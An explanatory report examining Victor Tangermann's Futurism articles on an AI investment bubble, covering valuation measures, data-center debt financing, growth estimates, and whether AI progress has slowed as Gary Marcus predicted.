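# Victor Tangermann's reporting on the AI investment boom and the risk of a bubble

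## Who is Victor Tangermann, and what has he written about an AI bubble?

Victor Tangermann is a senior editor at Futurism, a science and technology news site. He says he covers NASA and the private space industry, as well as artificial intelligence, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and technology and medical policy. According to its *About Us* page, Futurism began with a 2017 grant from the Knight Foundation and is owned by the media company Recurrent Ventures. Futurism earns most of its money from advertising. Since 2023, Tangermann has written a string of articles about people who think investors are paying too much for AI. He mostly reports their warnings, but often adds his own verdict.

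A bubble is a period when asset prices are far higher than the assets' future profits can justify. Nobody knows future profits in advance, so anyone who calls a bubble while it lasts is making a forecast. The usual measure is the price-to-earnings ratio (P/E), a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share.

The critics worry about capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers, chips and power equipment. AI companies want to spend so much because of scaling, which means improving AI models by using more data, more computing power and larger models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that the gains from scaling would run out. The machines are used for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs it to answer users. A company pays for training before the model goes on sale and for inference every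 time somebody asks a question.

### The warnings, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, told bank analysts that AI would be "the biggest bubble of all time". Business Insider's *Even the CEO of a top AI startup* (2023) reported the remark on 19 July. Mostaque added that the bubble had not started yet and that the technology was not ready for the financial industry. In *AI CEO Warns AI Will Be "Biggest Bubble of All Time"*, Tangermann asked why anyone should take his word for it. Three months earlier Mostaque had told a conference that "of course" AI was not a bubble. He had also raised over $100 million from investors and was telling them that AI needed $1 trillion more. Tangermann also mentioned a Forbes profile that accused Mostaque of exaggeration, which Mostaque denied. Tangermann guessed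 that Mostaque was hedging, since "you can't be wrong if you maintain that any outcome is possible." His skepticism is reasonable, but it only gives readers a reason to discount Mostaque's view and doesn't settle whether AI was a bubble.

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow published *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* in the science fiction magazine Locus on 18 December 2023. Doctorow (2023) assumed that AI was a bubble and asked what would remain afterwards. The dot-com boom, the run-up in internet shares that ended in a crash in 2000, left behind cheap servers and a generation of people who had learned to program. The fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom left fiber-optic cable that others could use. Cryptocurrency, in his view, left almost nothing.

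Doctorow doubted that large AI models would resemble the cable, because inference, or running a model to answer queries, uses electricity. Someone who bought a bankrupt company's model and servers for a small fraction of their original price would still have to pay for the power used by every query. So he considered how much customers would pay. Low-stakes users, such as people making pictures for a game, tolerate mistakes but pay little. High-stakes users, such as hospitals, could pay a lot, but they need a person to check the output. A radiologist who examines each X-ray as carefully as before and then also consults the AI costs the hospital more than a radiologist alone, but investors had been told that customers would save on staff. If revenue from all customers didn't cover running the servers and building new models, the commercial business would end. Doctorow wrote that he wasn't certain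 of the answer, but he expected small models and people with useful skills to survive.

The weak point in Doctorow's essay is his remark that he could not think of any use for AI that was both low-stakes and high-revenue. One of the first readers to comment suggested programming, where tools such as GitHub Copilot already helped people write code, and other readers then disputed how much time such tools saved. Tangermann covered the essay two days after it appeared, in *Cory Doctorow Blasts AI as a Fraud-Filled Bubble* (2023). Doctorow did call the bubble "full of fraud", but the point of his sentence was that it might still leave something of value behind.

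James Ferguson, founding partner of the British research firm MacroStrategy Partnership, made a case closer to the stock market on a Bloomberg podcast, which Daniel (2024) reported for Fortune on 8 July 2024 in *AI is effectively 'useless'*. Ferguson thought that hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with full confidence, might be hard to fix, and that a tool nobody can trust is useless. He thought the cost of the chips and the power to run them might put AI out of reach for many businesses. He also saw the market's gains concentrated in a few technology shares, as they had been before the dot-com crash. Investors were paying nearly 40 times yearly sales for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. That is a higher valuation than a price-to-earnings ratio of 40, because the two would be equal only if all of Nvidia's revenue were profit.

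Ferguson also admitted that no one can predict when a bubble will end. He said professional investors who expect a crash keep buying because a manager who sits out one more good quarter may be fired. Futurism's archive page on bubbles lists Tangermann's article under the headline "Expert Warns That AI Industry Due for Huge Collapse". The word "due" suggests a timetable, though Ferguson had declined to give one.

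The gap between headline and source was much wider in Tangermann's coverage of Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to announce that they had reached artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined level at which a machine matches human ability in all areas. He said that if AI is a new industrial revolution, it should bring similar economic growth, and his own benchmark was a world economy growing at 10 percent. Tangermann (2025) covered the interview on 22 February 2025 under the headline *Microsoft CEO Admits That AI Is Generating Basically No Value*.

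Tangermann writes that Nadella "is admitting" that generative AI has not created much value so far, but none of the remarks he quotes amounts to that admission. A technology could be worth a great deal and still fall far short of lifting world growth to 10 percent. Editors often write headlines, but this claim appears in the body of the article as well as in the headline. A blogger objected to the headline in Birchtree's *Worst headline of 2025 contender just dropped*. Tangermann does better on Nadella's conduct. He points out that Microsoft had put $12 billion into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had joined Stargate, a $500 billion data-center project. These commitments suggest that Nadella does not think the product is worthless, which counts against the headline.

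Tangermann's article on the economist Torsten Slok, discussed below, followed in July 2025. On 21 November 2025, he published *Top Economist Warns That AI Data Center Investments Are "Digital Lettuce"* (Tangermann, 2025), about David McWilliams, an economist, podcaster and author of a history of money. McWilliams compared the equipment investors were buying to lettuce because it would spoil. Tangermann noted that Nvidia had just beaten Wall Street's expectations, and added in his own voice that AI companies' revenues "continue to lag far behind" their valuations. McWilliams had spoken to Fortune the day before. Lichtenberg (2025), in *One of the world's most popular economists*, put two forecasts in the headline, that AI would "undoubtedly" crash and that the United States would "be just fine anyway", while Tangermann's headline included only the warning.

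He returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Bloomberg Finds That the AI Industry's Finances Are a "Wobbly House of Cards"*. *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation*, published on 2 November 2026, is about circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another's purchases.

Futurism publishes a lot on this theme, and some of it is by Tangermann's colleagues. Landymore wrote *Sam Altman Says the Quiet Part Out Loud*, about the OpenAI chief executive telling reporters in August 2025 that investors were getting overexcited. Maggie Harrison Dupré wrote "AI Is Starting to Look Like the Dot Com Bubble". Joe Wilkins wrote "OpenAI May Be in Major Trouble Financially" and a later Doctorow story, *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse*.

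### The Slok article

Torsten Slok is chief economist of Apollo Global Management, an American investment firm. He wrote in a note that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were "more overvalued than they were in the 1990s". His evidence was a chart comparing their P/E ratios with those of the rest of the index. *The AI Bubble* (Singh, 2025) dates the note to 16 July 2025.

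If a company's shares cost $100 and it earned $4 per share over the past year, its P/E is 25. If analysts expect it to earn $5 per share over the next twelve months, its forward P/E, the price divided by forecast profit, is 20. If a second company's shares also cost $100 but it earns only $2 per share, its P/E is 50, and the buyer is paying for growth. If profit rises to $8 per share within a few years, the buyer will have paid 12.5 times earnings, which is cheap. If profit stays at $2 and other investors settle on a more ordinary P/E of 20, the shares will fall to $40 and the buyer will lose 60 percent, even though the company's profit didn't fall.

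A high P/E therefore shows that investors expect a lot. Calling the companies "overvalued" means that investors expect too much, which no chart of P/E ratios can show, because it depends on profits the companies have not yet earned. Slok's claim that they were overvalued was his own judgment.

In *Economist Warns the AI Bubble Is Worse Than Immediately Before the Dot-Com Implosion*, Tangermann reports Slok's central sentence accurately, and his headline is close to it, since Slok had written of "the AI bubble today". But he paraphrases Slok's "more overvalued" as "far more overvalued", and he calls the ten companies "the top ten performing companies", although they are the ten largest. He explains that a high P/E means a high price relative to earnings, but does not mention that Slok used forward ratios. Morris (2025) does mention it in *Apollo's chief economist warns the AI bubble is even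 worse*, Fortune's report of 17 July. The omission matters because forward ratios depend on analysts' forecasts and look too low when the forecasts are too hopeful.

Both reports also use the ten companies as a proxy for AI. Apple sells phones and Amazon runs an online shop, and their share prices reflect those businesses too. Slok's ratio cannot isolate the part of the price that investors pay for AI.

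Besides reporting on the note, Tangermann makes his own case. He recalls the sell-off of more than $1 trillion earlier in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could train a competitive model with far less computing power. He mentions that the AI critic Ed Zitron had compared the boom to the subprime mortgage crisis. He also sets a forecast by the research firm S&P Global, that generative AI would bring in $85 billion a year by 2029, against the more than $60 billion that Meta planned in capital spending for 2025 alone. That comparison is loose, because a data center lasts several years and one year's spending should be compared with several years' revenue. Meta also makes its money from advertising, so it can profit from AI without selling any. Tangermann omits that the market had recovered from the sell-off by then, although Morris notes that the S&P 500 was close to its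 all-time high.

No one in the article disagrees with Slok. Tangermann questioned Mostaque's motives at length, but he did not question those of Apollo, an investment firm with positions of its own. People with the opposite view were not hard to find. A month later, Fortune (2025) cited Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush and Richard Saperstein of the investment adviser Treasury Partners, who both stressed AI's long-term potential.

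One objection is that today's giants make large profits, while many dot-com companies made losses. Morris acknowledges this in one sentence but argues that the profits still do not justify the prices. Edwards (2025), in *Sam Altman might be right*, made a similar point about OpenAI, arguing that its $13 billion in revenue and fast-growing use meant this was no bubble "in the tulip mania sense". But the $13 billion was revenue, not profit, and OpenAI was a private company outside Slok's ten.

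The reply does little to weaken Slok's ratio, which already accounts for profit by dividing by it. Profitable companies can also be terrible purchases. Ferguson observed that Cisco and Intel, the dominant hardware makers of the dot-com years, have largely disappointed investors since. The reply is a stronger objection to the word "worse" in the headline. A company with large profits can write off a failed investment and carry on, while a loss-making startup would close, so the same fall in share prices might do less damage than it did in 2000.

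Slok's measure supports the claim that the AI boom is "worse than the dot-com bubble," but two others do not. Fortune (2025) reported in September that Deutsche Bank put Nvidia at about 50 times earnings, while in the dot-com years Cisco had passed 200 and Microsoft had reached 80. Slok can still be right about the ten as a group, since the largest companies of the late 1990s included General Electric and Exxon, whose lower ratios would have pulled the average down. For the whole market, the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) uses the Shiller P/E, which divides prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over ten years to reduce the effect of any one unusual year. It peaked at 44.19 in December 1999 and passed 40 in November 2025, so shares were very expensive, but not quite as expensive as at the dot-com peak.

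Tangermann's article presented an argument that Slok had addressed to investors to general readers, explaining the key term and naming the main companies. Most of these readers would never have opened a note from Apollo. Reporting Slok's opinion accurately adds no evidence that he is right, but readers can miss this when the opinion is repeated. In August 2025 Mind Matters' *Warning signs that the AI bubble is due to collapse* put Tangermann's article first in a list of such signs. A reader who had also seen the Fortune report and the original note would have met the warning four times, all based on the same chart.

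## Can AI revenue pay for the data centers?

In his article of 21 September 2026, *Bloomberg Finds That the AI Industry's Finances Are a "Wobbly House of Cards"*, Tangermann considers what might happen to the economy if AI development slows down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all argued for a slowdown because they thought advanced AI might endanger humanity. Investors disliked the idea. Taking much of his reasoning from Bloomberg, Tangermann argues that technology companies have spent and borrowed enormous sums to build data centers, and that the American economy now depends on that spending. If the spending stops, he thinks a crisis on the scale of the dot-com crash could follow, though he concedes that this has not yet been tested.

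The argument depends on whether the data centers will earn enough to repay the people who financed them. If they do, the debt is ordinary business debt, and a slowdown would be unpleasant but survivable.

### Is AI spending half of American growth?

Tangermann writes that, according to "the latest estimates", AI-related spending accounts for roughly half of US gross domestic product (GDP) growth. Bloomberg was a little more careful, attributing the figure of "about half" to "some estimates" in a passage that Mark (2026) reposted on the Investment Watch Blog.

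Estimates of how much AI spending has contributed to economic growth differ widely. The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics calculated that without it the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.6 percent in the first half of 2025, half the actual rate, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in the economics blog Noahpinion. Naroff (2026), an economist writing in the Philadelphia Inquirer, put AI's share of growth in the same six months at about a quarter. In the March draft of *Financing the AI Buildout*, Columbia Business School professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) attributed essentially all of the growth in the last quarter of 2025 to AI infrastructure.

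Imports could explain some of the spread. GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys $1 billion of servers made in Taiwan, statisticians add $1 billion to investment and subtract $1 billion as imports, so GDP doesn't change. Anyone comparing AI spending with GDP growth therefore has to subtract imported chips first. The adjustment can be large because equipment is about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center. If all of it came from abroad, only the remaining third would add to American GDP. The actual share is higher because some of the equipment's price pays for American design and assembly.

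Growth also measures change, so if companies spend $800 billion on data centers one year and the same amount the next, the second year's spending adds nothing to growth, even though the builders still have work. This partly supports Tangermann, because AI spending would only have to level off for the boost to disappear. But losing half of a year's growth would slow the economy, not shrink it, and on Pantheon's figures it would still have grown. Van Nieuwerburgh is gloomier, and told Columbia Business School that the country would "basically be in a recession" without data centers.

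These calculations don't measure what the money and workers would have produced otherwise. The economist Paul Donovan told Fortune (2025) that AI may lower current growth by diverting resources. For example, data centers push up regional electricity prices, which leaves households with less to spend elsewhere. The "about half" figure is fair for some quarters, but it is a poor guide to how much the country would lose if the boom ended.

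### What the companies spend and what AI earns

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion. The news site Tom's Hardware put the same four companies' spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

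In the September draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh adds Oracle to the four and projects that the five companies will spend more than $800 billion in 2026. That would exceed their combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in, for the first time. Until late 2025, the big AI companies paid for their data centers almost entirely out of past profits, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so it hardly mattered to them whether lenders were nervous.

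Van Nieuwerburgh expects about $10.3 trillion of investment in American AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, compares this with 2.2 percent for the railroads and 1.1 percent for the internet and telecoms boom. The projection assumes that companies will finish 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. They may not, since the research firm Bernstein, cited by Parekh, estimates that only about 35 percent of the planned American pipeline is credible.

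Revenue is harder to determine, partly because AI companies often quote annualized figures. An annualized rate is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Suppose a company's monthly sales rise steadily from $1 billion to $5 billion over a year. Its annualized rate at the end is $60 billion, but it has earned only about $36 billion. The rate is a reasonable guide to the next year if customers stay, but for a growing company it overstates the revenue available to pay last year's bills. The figure of about $60 billion that interest.co.nz gives for Anthropic is an annualized rate, and it is only rumored.

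The consulting firm Bain, which interest.co.nz also cites, calculates that paying for the computing power needed by 2030 will take about $2 trillion a year in new AI revenue. The venture investor Tunguz uses a lower target of $1.35 trillion. Reaching it in five years from roughly $150 billion today would take growth of 55 percent a year. Amazon's cloud business is growing at 37 percent, Microsoft's at 43 percent and Google's at 82 percent, so the required pace is within the range that large companies are managing now. Those rates include customers who don't use AI, and AI sales alone may be growing faster. But five years of 55 percent growth would increase AI revenue ninefold, to nearly as much as the world now spends on business software. Gary Marcus expects competition to lower prices, which would make that harder.

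### The yearly bill for one data center

Because a data center lasts for years, it is more useful to ask how much one site must earn each year. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs $8.2 billion, made up of $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. At the same cost per megawatt, a 100-megawatt site would cost $4.1 billion, about two-thirds of it for equipment.

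Depreciation spreads that cost over the years the assets are useful. If the equipment lasts 5 years and the building and power supply last 20, the equipment costs about $547 million a year and the rest about $68 million, for a total of $615 million a year.

If the owner borrows 90 percent of the cost, or $3.69 billion, interest adds about $258 million in the first year at a rate of 7 percent, or about $554 million at 15 percent. That brings the yearly total to $873 million at the lower rate and nearly $1.17 billion at the higher one. The lower rate is close to what investors charged on the debt for Meta's largest data center. The higher rate reflects the trouble at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power. The yield on one of its bonds rose above 15 percent in October 2026, according to Parekh. CoreWeave does not pay that rate on bonds it has already sold, but the yield is a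 rough guide to what new unsecured borrowing might cost it.

Borrowing 90 percent of everything, including the chips, is an extreme assumption. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites a Morgan Stanley projection that debt will cover about 40 percent of the investment overall, because the big technology companies buy much of the equipment with their own money. At 40 percent debt and 7 percent interest, the site's yearly bill would be about $730 million. Shareholders would want a return on the rest, but unlike lenders, they can wait for it.

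The life of the chips matters more than the interest rate. Depreciation falls from $615 million to $410 million if the chips last eight years, and rises to about $979 million if better chips make them uncompetitive after three. Extending their life from three years to eight saves almost twice as much as cutting the interest rate from 15 percent to 7.

Companies choose, within limits, the lifespans they use in their accounts, so changing these is also the easiest way to make profits look higher. Stretching the chips' life from five years to six would add about $91 million a year to the site's reported profit without adding any revenue. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 crash, accused Oracle, Meta and others of doing this. *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs* (Nolan, 2025) reports Burry's estimate that the practice could inflate the industry's profits by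 $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Whether he is right depends on how long old chips keep earning money, and the newest ones are too new for anyone to know. A chip that is too slow for training the best models may still be good enough to answer users' questions.

A slowdown in AI development, which Tangermann worries about in his article, could make it easier for AI revenue to cover the cost of the data centers. Chips lose their value mainly because better ones arrive, so existing chips would stay useful for longer if progress slowed. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that delays in building new capacity could also raise the value of existing sites by limiting competition. But chipmakers would suffer, and so would anyone who had borrowed on the assumption that demand would keep growing rapidly.

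Electricity is an additional but smaller cost. A site drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $53 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Doctorow worried that the power bill would stop anyone from running a bankrupt company's servers. On these numbers, a buyer who got the site for very little would avoid most of the yearly cost, so the data center could keep running even if its original investors lost nearly everything.

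### Meta's Hyperion and the debt outside the accounts

Some of the borrowing is hard to see because it is off-balance-sheet. A separate entity borrows the money, so the debt doesn't appear in the accounts of the company that will use the data center. Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Hyperion, a roughly 2-gigawatt data center that Meta is building in Louisiana.

Meta first owned the whole project, then sold 80 percent of it to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 the joint venture, called Beignet, borrowed $27 billion against a project worth about $30 billion. Debt therefore made up 90 percent of the project's financing, compared with about 25 percent of Meta's own, measured by the book value of its equity. The $30 billion probably doesn't include the chips, because it comes to $1.5 billion per 100 megawatts, close to the $1.3 billion that Van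 Nieuwerburgh allows for a building and its power supply.

Meta will be the only tenant. It has agreed to five four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049, and may leave at each renewal. If it leaves, the venture puts the property up for sale, and Meta must make up the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. Under American accounting rules, Meta currently lists neither the future rent nor the guarantee as a debt, because it isn't yet certain which it will owe.

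Beignet's debt yields 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. Meta pays the extra interest through higher rent, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that it will come to more than $5 billion over the life of the bond. In return, Meta's accounts look like those of a software company, which investors value more highly than a company that owns buildings. Other big cloud companies also keep commitments off their balance sheets. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that the biggest cloud companies had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets.

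Lenders have two protections, Meta's rent and Meta's guarantee, and both depend on Meta. The guarantee would cost Meta the most when data centers were hard to sell, and its own AI business would likely be doing badly then too. Schmedders (2026), citing Van Nieuwerburgh's paper in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, writes that the project will have $1.12 available for every $1 it owes in debt payments. That margin is thin, since a fall of about 11 percent in the project's income would eliminate it. But Meta is a very profitable company with other businesses, and it can afford the rent even if Hyperion turns out to be a mistake.

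### The autumn of 2026

CoreWeave has much less to fall back on. It leases data centers for 15 years or more and rents the capacity to customers for shorter periods, and Microsoft alone supplied about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025. In mid-October, CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a week. Parekh cites a New York Times report that bond investors were pricing in a more than 60 percent chance that the company would miss its obligations. Its chief executive called the moves irrational. Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032, which reassures lenders but means that a chip supplier is backing its own customer. Across the industry, companies issued $23 billion of AI debt in September, down from $113 billion in June.

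The shares of larger companies fell too. In his article of 2 November, Tangermann treats Alphabet's loss of more than half a trillion dollars in market value, the largest in its history, as a sign that the circle of AI companies funding one another might collapse. But the shares fell because Alphabet had reported that search advertising was growing more slowly than expected, according to Tangermann's colleague Landymore (2026) in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*. Landymore blames the slowdown on Alphabet's difficulty making money from AI search. The slowdown is bad news about AI revenue, but it has little to do with circular financing.

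According to Schmedders, the companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November. AI shares rallied at the end of November, but Xinhua reported another sell-off on 4 December.

Anthropic went public on 18 November and was valued at $1.5 trillion. Within days, its shares fell 12 percent in a single day, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 3.7 percent. If the rumored $60 billion in annualized revenue was about right, buyers paid 25 times sales. Like a high P/E, that price doesn't show whether customers are paying enough to cover the data centers, and neither does the fall in the shares.

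Central banks were more worried about the debt. Reuters reported in late November that the Bank of England had called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and had warned that trouble in one area could spread to others. The European Central Bank gave a similar warning that month. Schmedders, a finance professor at the business school IMD, explains that trouble could spread even if no one goes bankrupt. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for the entities financing Hyperion and another Meta data center, in Texas, so an investor who held all three might have been less diversified than they thought.

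### The case for a boom

Azeem Azhar, an analyst who writes the newsletter Exponential View, thinks people call things bubbles too easily. He says prices can run ahead of earnings in a boom as well as in a bubble, but in a boom the earnings eventually catch up. He built five gauges to tell the two apart. The gauges measure economic strain, industry strain, revenue growth, valuations and funding quality, and he tested them against earlier booms and crashes. He counts one red gauge as a boom, two as a reason for caution, and three or more as a bubble. Nolan reports that only industry strain was red in November 2025. AI revenue over the previous twelve months covered about one-sixth of the industry's investment.

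A data center's yearly bill is only a fraction of its price, so revenue equal to one-sixth of spending on new data centers is closer to enough than it sounds. In the example above, with 40 percent debt at 7 percent interest, the site needed to earn about 18 percent of its cost each year before paying for power and staff. One-sixth is about 17 percent, which would nearly cover the yearly ownership costs of one year's new data centers, but revenue has to cover those from previous years too. So AI was earning too little in late 2025, but the shortfall was much smaller than the ratio suggests, and fast growth could close it. The funding gauge was already worsening then, and it should pick up the kind of trouble the debt market has had since.

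The damage from a crash might also be smaller than Tangermann suggests. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a $10 trillion fall in share values would reduce spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP, because people spend about 2 cents less for each dollar they lose on shares. That probably wouldn't cause a recession by itself. By the same rule, the $4.2 trillion loss that Schmedders mentions would reduce spending by $84 billion, even if Americans had owned all the shares. These estimates leave out the construction that would stop and the loans that might go bad. Bivens thinks the financing is sturdier than it was in the housing bubble, but Schmedders is much less sure.

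Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged in January that the risks to financial stability looked moderate, as long as AI companies met high expectations for their earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh, who has probably done more than anyone to describe the hidden debt, wrote in March that it would be premature to call the build-out a systemic risk, one that could bring down the wider financial system. He repeated that view in a later Brookings podcast, which Xu Chao (许) summarized for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *史上最大投资潮*. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that structures like Hyperion's have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt and that banks hold roughly half of it. He wants companies and lenders to disclose who owes what to whom, because no one can currently tell how much of any loss would fall on the banks.

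## Has AI progress slowed, as Gary Marcus predicted?

Investors who paid for the data centers were betting that AI models would keep improving. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, has argued since 2022 that scaling would disappoint them. He expected the technical gains to dwindle and AI companies to end up selling nearly identical products at prices too low to cover their costs. His technical forecast has held up poorly, but the economic one is still unresolved and depends less on the technical one than he suggests.

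### From scaling laws to price wars

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI found that language models got steadily better at predicting words as developers trained them on more data. Such patterns, which they called scaling laws, have diminishing returns. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's prediction error by 10 percent. The first increase lowers the error from 100 to 90 and the second lowers it to 81, so the second gain is smaller and takes ten times as much computing power. Anyone who keeps paying for more computing power must believe that small reductions in error bring large gains in ability.

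In March 2022, Marcus made two objections to relying on scaling laws in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. First, scaling laws are only observations, so they might stop holding, as the long trend of improvement in computer chips arguably had. Second, they measure the wrong thing, because a model can get better at predicting words without understanding more. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to continue a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combined neural networks with the kind of explicit rules used in algebra and ordinary software.

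In *CONFIRMED*, from November 2024, Marcus argued that larger models cost more to train, but that every company was "landing in more or less the same place", so none had a lasting advantage over its rivals. He predicted that models would become a commodity and that price wars would keep revenue low while chips remained expensive. Profits would therefore be "elusive", he argued, and the bubble might burst quickly once investors noticed.

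Competitors can reach the same level because nobody is improving or because everybody is improving at the same speed. Customers will shop around in either case, so Marcus could be right about profits even if AI progress hasn't slowed.

### Orion and GPT-5

Marcus suggested in his 2022 essay that scaling might already be close to diminishing returns. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which Marcus later acknowledged many people saw as a radical advance over GPT-3. In a retrospective, he conceded that he had written the essay "too soon", though he meant that the world hadn't been ready for it.

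Marcus got better evidence in November 2024, when the trade publication The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by noticeably less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better at coding. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up the first stage of training had leveled off. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* points out that Sutskever's company had much less money than its competitors, so he stood to benefit if money mattered less. Even so, Orion disappointed people who had expected another jump as large as the last. But one weak model can't show that a whole approach has reached its limit, so Orion didn't justify the word "confirmed" in Marcus's title.

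OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that within days more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to get an older model back. On the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of the month fell from 75 to 14 percent in an hour. In *GPT-5*, Marcus called the model "the latest incremental advance" and noted that OpenAI had lost its clear technical lead and was cutting prices.

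Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch and that the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he thought at least two of the three main models sold under the GPT-5 name were the best of their kind. OpenAI had also released several models since GPT-4, so people were comparing GPT-5 with much newer models, which made the improvement look small even if the total gain since GPT-4 was large.

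Marcus also defined "a wall" in that post: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." Nearly every technology fits that description, and so would an AI industry advancing at record speed. His 2022 warning about diminishing returns was more useful because later models could prove it wrong.

Marcus told Fortune that GPT-5 was the main reason for that month's fall in share prices, which took $1 trillion off the S&P 500. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) lists other possible causes, including Altman's remark about overexcited investors and an MIT survey in which 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

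Futurism covered all this enthusiastically, but Tangermann's colleagues wrote the articles. Landymore reported Marcus's view of Orion in *AI Expert Warns Crash Is Imminent As AI Improvements Hit Brick Wall*. Noor Al-Sibai called GPT-5 "a bit of a dud" in *OpenAI Has a Major Problem on Its Hands With GPT-5*, published five days after the model's release. Wilkins went furthest, writing in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI* that "the tech really isn't getting better". He also described "scalable AI" as a strategy of putting financial growth ahead of useful technology, which confuses a business term with the technical one.

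### How reasoning models changed scaling

When the Orion reports appeared, OpenAI had already previewed o1, a reasoning model, and Landymore mentioned it as a possible way around the slowdown. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

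Scaling used to mean building a larger model and training it on more text. It now also means giving the model more practice on problems with checkable answers and letting it compute for longer on each question. These methods still have diminishing returns. On reasoning-heavy tests, raising a model's score from 20 to 80 percent commonly takes about a hundred times as much computing per question. Longer computation also moves some of the cost from training to inference, so each answer costs more.

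Marcus can fairly say that the "pure" scaling he criticized in 2022 was not enough and that companies had to add something to it. But reasoning models are still large language models and still improve with more computing power, so investors who bet on more chips in 2024 were roughly right about the technology.

### What the models have done since

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed with one of the method's inventors in AXRP's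 *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours, almost five doublings in 20 months. The comparison is rough because METR had added harder tasks by then, but METR estimates that the current pace is even faster, with one doubling every 3.6 months.

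People vary a lot in how long they take to complete tasks, so the time horizons are less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as this variation would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. But the doubling time, which is the relevant measure of whether progress has slowed, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

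Naam (2026) makes a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used data from inside OpenAI and Google to find the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. At that ratio, a model with an estimated horizon of ten hours would have an actual horizon of only about 18 minutes at OpenAI. This should worry anyone who uses METR's chart to forecast sales. But it doesn't show a slowdown, because OpenAI's internal horizon also grew between June and October, although much less than the forecasts implied.

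Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions across many subjects, have also risen quickly. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8 percent when they introduced it in January 2025. GPT-5, supposedly a disappointment, scored 42 percent that August, according to the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2 percent in November 2026, but it was allowed to use tools, which account for part of the gain.

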